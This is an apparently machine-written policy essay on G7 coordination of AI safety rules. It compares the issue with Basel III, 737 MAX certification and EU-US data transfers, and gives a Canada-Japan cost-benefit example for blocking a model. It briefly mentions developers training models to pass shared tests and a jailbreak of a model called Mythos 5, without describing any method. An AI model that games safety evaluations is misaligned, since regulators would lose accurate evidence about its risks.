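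Recent departures from Basel III seem to be driven more by competition than by experiment. Eurofi (2026) reports that Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and that most will apply from January 2027. In March American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan and proposed a new one, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). They were still preparing the final version on 1 December (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reports that the Commission planned permanent changes to its market-risk rules to keep a level playing field with the United States. It was responding to what American banks would be allowed to do, before anyone could know whether the American approach was safer. Eurofi warns that such divergence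 leaves some risks unaddressed and encourages firms to move activities to less regulated markets.

The economist Raghuram Rajan makes a more hopeful case for different AI rules in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*. He argues that American companies develop chatbots quickly under light rules, then find cheap ways to comply with stricter European ones when they expand. The safer designs may then spread back to the United States. He admits that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up. His argument is therefore stronger for mistakes that people notice early and can repair, such as a chatbot's false statements, than for a model that can attack hospitals.

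Countries also need comparable information to learn from one another. ProMarket observed that governments were writing AI rules without a common language or factual base. If Italy counts every AI incident and Canada counts only deaths, comparing their figures won't show which country's rule works better. Common reporting would help make the figures comparable while leaving both rules in place.

The comparison with banking holds for tests. If every institute uses the same ones, developers will train their models to pass them, and all the institutes will miss the same dangers. Each institute should therefore keep some tests private. Romano (2019) was wary of harmonised measurement as well as harmonised rules. The comparison is weaker for the spread of harm, because people in every G7 country already use the same few models. A flaw in one of them would reach all seven countries even if their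 laws were entirely different.

### What consensus leaves out

Critics say that consensus produces what Drezner calls "sham standards". Every G7 member can block a text, and members disagree most about the demanding parts, so the final version contains only what the least willing member accepts. The ministers' weak passage on AI and energy is an example. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) adds that a summit may just rubber-stamp deals its members have made elsewhere.

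But the Basel supervisors also work by consensus, and they have agreed on strict numerical rules. Under Basel III, a bank that uses its own risk model must report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives, which limits how far the model can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the capital it needs rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. A similar floor would be useful in AI, where the EU's code lets each developer define its own tiers of risk.

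The supervisors could not make governments keep the agreement. Wilkes (2026) reports in *Europe's next chore* that American regulators have rejected the floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own. Consensus can still produce a precise text when it is negotiated by a small committee of specialists who already regulate an industry. Most AI ministers do not have that experience, and even after specialists agree, the disagreement may return when each country writes the text into law.

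### Who benefits from a common rule

A government with many developers or a large market has the most influence over a common rule. Large companies can help write it and afford to comply. Weaker states and small companies then have to accept the result. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, warned that companies may try to capture AI rules as governments compete. Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be that America or Europe exports its own rules and forces the other to adopt them.

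Different rules in each country can favour large companies even more than shared rules do. A test that costs €1 million takes 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns €10 billion, and 5% from one that earns €20 million. If seven countries each require a different test, the small company's cost rises to 35% of its revenue, while the large one pays less than 0.1%. *Position* (2026) argues that fragmented AI rules work as a trade barrier that burdens smaller firms and favours incumbents. Faveri and colleagues also say that compatible rules lower barriers for new companies. Google's charitable arm funded their report, and Google would also save money under compatible rules, but the calculation above is the same whoever funded the report. Governments can also exempt small companies, as California does from most of its frontier duties.

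Separate rules do not reliably protect weaker states either. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify all Canadian-built aircraft and impose a 50% tariff on them because Canada had not certified several American-made Gulfstream business jets. Canada's transport minister said he did not interfere in certification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). But his department approved the last two models on 23 February, less than four weeks after the threat. Newsday (2026) reported that the American regulator had itself approved those two models only conditionally, and that Gulfstream had until the end of the year to prove that ice would not stop their fuel systems from working properly.

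The episode shows that one G7 member will use safety approvals as leverage against another, although the timing doesn't prove that Canada gave way, since officials were already discussing the aircraft with the manufacturers. A British government that refused an American model could face a similar threat, and its refusal would be easier to defend if the model had failed a test that Washington had also accepted.

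The objection about power applies to mutual recognition too, since nearly all the approvals would come from the United States.

### A club without China

Bitter ends his account of Evian by noting that the G7 excludes China from its framework, which leaves open whether the framework can claim universal legitimacy. This combines two objections. The first is that the rules would be unfair, because the seven countries have about a tenth of the world's people and the rest would have no vote on rules that might affect them. The second is that the rules would be ineffective, because a limit that Chinese developers ignore won't keep dangerous models out of circulation.

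The G7 can answer the objection about fairness by claiming less authority over other countries. Its members are entitled to agree on rules for their own companies, but they have a weaker right to press those rules on Kenya or Brazil. France did invite both countries, along with three others, into the preparations for the Evian summit, but future hosts need not do the same. The Basel committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, began in 1974 and admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009, after a financial crisis. By then many developing countries had adopted banking rules that they had no part in writing.

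The objection about results is harder to answer, but members could exchange safety information with China on narrow technical questions, as they have in aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American regulator invited China's aviation authority, among others, to help review how it had approved the aircraft. But China was a large customer for the MAX and wanted it to be safe. In AI, China is a rival, and both sides would worry that the other could learn how to attack from tests of a model's hacking ability.

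### The power to say no

The objection that matters most to governments has four steps:

1. Citizens hold their own government responsible when a product harms them.
2. Evidence about a new model is incomplete, and governments differ in how much risk they accept.
3. A common limit, or a promise to accept another country's approval, will sometimes require a government to admit a model it thinks dangerous.
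4. The government will therefore refuse to make the promise, or will break it when it matters.

Lancieri expects harmonisation to face strong resistance because national interests differ and the stakes are high. But governments have agreed to rely on each other in aviation and data protection.

Under a 2011 agreement, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on each other's tests and decisions "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives*, 2021). EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later said the agreement had led his agency to involve itself less and less in aircraft the FAA had approved.

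That reliance failed with the 737 MAX. A fault in a single sensor could make its flight software repeatedly push the nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing and did not know enough about the software to judge it independently. The FAA had also certified the MAX partly under rules from 1967, because it was a modified version of an older aircraft. It had followed the internationally harmonised procedure for modified aircraft, which did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes. The team's chairman wrote that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

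EASA had kept its power to act alone. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, after China and a day before the FAA. EASA (2020) says about 20 of its experts then worked on the aircraft for around 20 months. According to its later report, the agency asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew its own conclusions and ran its own flight tests. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that some European countries kept their own bans for a time even after EASA cleared the aircraft.

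Governments can share evidence and still make their own decisions. AI testing closely resembles aircraft certification in that developers run most of the tests on their own models, much as Boeing approved much of its own aircraft. They also often release a new model as an update of an old one, as Boeing also did. But AI testers have no equivalent of the decades of crash investigations that aviation regulators could learn from.

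EASA's power also differs from an export control because it restricts what can be used in Europe, not what other countries can obtain. Europeans bear most of the burden when EASA grounds an American aircraft, whereas much of the harm from Washington blocking an American model falls on foreigners who had no say. A government can reasonably insist on its right to keep a product out and still accept some limits on how it cuts off other countries.

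An approval can be lost when the law behind it changes or proves too weak, as data protection shows. The EU restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. This is a kind of recognition, because a country's laws need only be "substantially equivalent" to the EU's, not identical (Clifford Chance, 2025). The European Commission has accepted American protection three times. The EU's highest court annulled the first decision in 2015 and the second in 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU privacy standards and Europeans had too little redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

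The third arrangement dates from 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A lower EU court upheld it in 2025, and an appeal is pending. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss without cause members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the arrangement. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC and says the whole structure has collapsed. This is a campaigner's view, since noyb's founder, Max Schrems, brought the two successful cases. EU and US officials say the ruling changes nothing in practice.

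A European government that relied on American AI tests would be exposed in the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs such tests, is part of the department that issued the June order. If new leaders told it to test less, its past reputation would not protect governments that relied on its tests. The consequences would differ, because companies that lost the data arrangement could still use standard contracts that EU law permits, but no contract lets a customer keep using a hosted model that Washington has blocked.

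### One measurement, two decisions

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes test the same American model in the same way, and both find that it raises a criminal's chance of breaking into a hospital network from 2% to 5%. Both governments can keep the model off their markets. In this example, Japan's hospitals have older computer systems, so each successful attack does more damage there.

| | Canada | Japan |
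|---|---|---|
| Increase in attackers' success rate | 3 points | 3 points |
| Expected attempts a year | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of each success | $10 million | $25 million |
| Added harm a year | $60 million | $150 million |
| Benefit of the model a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

Neither government has made a mistake, and more precise tests wouldn't make them agree. If the true increase were anywhere between 2 and 4 points, Canada would still gain from the model, and Japan would at best break even.

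Common standards can settle the success rates, the margin of error and the test conditions. Shared incident reports could improve the estimates of attempts and costs. The remaining questions are political, such as how much a delayed operation matters compared with cheaper software, and whether to accept a small chance of a disaster. With a common limit of 4 points, Japan would have to admit a model whose costs to Japan exceed its benefits by $50 million a year. With a limit of 2 points, Canada would give up a net gain of $40 million. Under mutual recognition, Japan would lose the same $50 million by accepting Canada's approval.

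Interoperability lets each government decide for itself, but Japan's refusal may not protect its hospitals, because attackers can use the model from Canada. If refusal prevents only a fifth of the added attacks, Japan still suffers $120 million of harm and loses all the benefit, leaving it $70 million worse off than if it had allowed the model. Refusal leaves Japan better off only if it prevents more than two-thirds of the added harm.

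The power to refuse a model therefore protects countries from hacking less than governments may assume. It works better against harm that occurs where people use the model, such as bad medical advice. Japan would get more protection from hacking if the model had stronger safeguards everywhere, which Japan can get only by agreement with the United States or the developer.

### Limits on a sudden cut-off

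Governments that won't give up the power to stop a model might accept modest conditions on how they use that power, such as notice, shared evidence, time limits and review.

A long public notice period is unrealistic when criminals could use the weakness in the meantime, but a government could warn its allies' security agencies privately. Washington could have done this in June when it sent Anthropic the order. The warning would not have preserved anyone's access, but hospitals and banks could have heard from their own authorities what to do next.

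Sharing evidence is more useful, because it lets allies check the reason for a control. The team that reviewed the 737 MAX recommended that, after an accident, the FAA share safety information with other countries "to the maximum extent possible". If Washington had given the UK's AI Security Institute the details of Amazon's jailbreak, the institute could have compared the jailbreak with the weaknesses it had already found. Intelligence about a foreign spy service would be harder to share, but the technical evidence would often be enough to judge how dangerous the model was.

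A time limit makes officials give reasons if they want to renew an order. Under the 14-day limit already suggested for trusted partners, officials would have had to explain on 26 June why they were restoring Mythos 5 only to American organisations. But renewal can become routine. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one over Iran every year since 1979.

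Review by someone outside the department would make it harder to renew the order routinely. Courts are too slow to do this. The EU's court annulled the first data arrangement 15 years after it began and the second after four, while a frontier model may lead for only a few months. A panel of experts from several institutes could give an opinion within ten days. It could not overrule Washington, but if it published a finding that the evidence was weak, officials would find it awkward to renew the order. Regular review can also work without a dispute. The law firm BCLP notes that the European Commission may keep reassessing the data arrangement as American law changes.

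None of these conditions would have prevented the June order, and an American government that wanted to pressure its allies could ignore them all. It might still agree to them in exchange for similar protections from the EU, which can now order an American model off its market. American companies would like warning, evidence and a chance to respond before that happens, and Washington could offer the same before it blocks an export.
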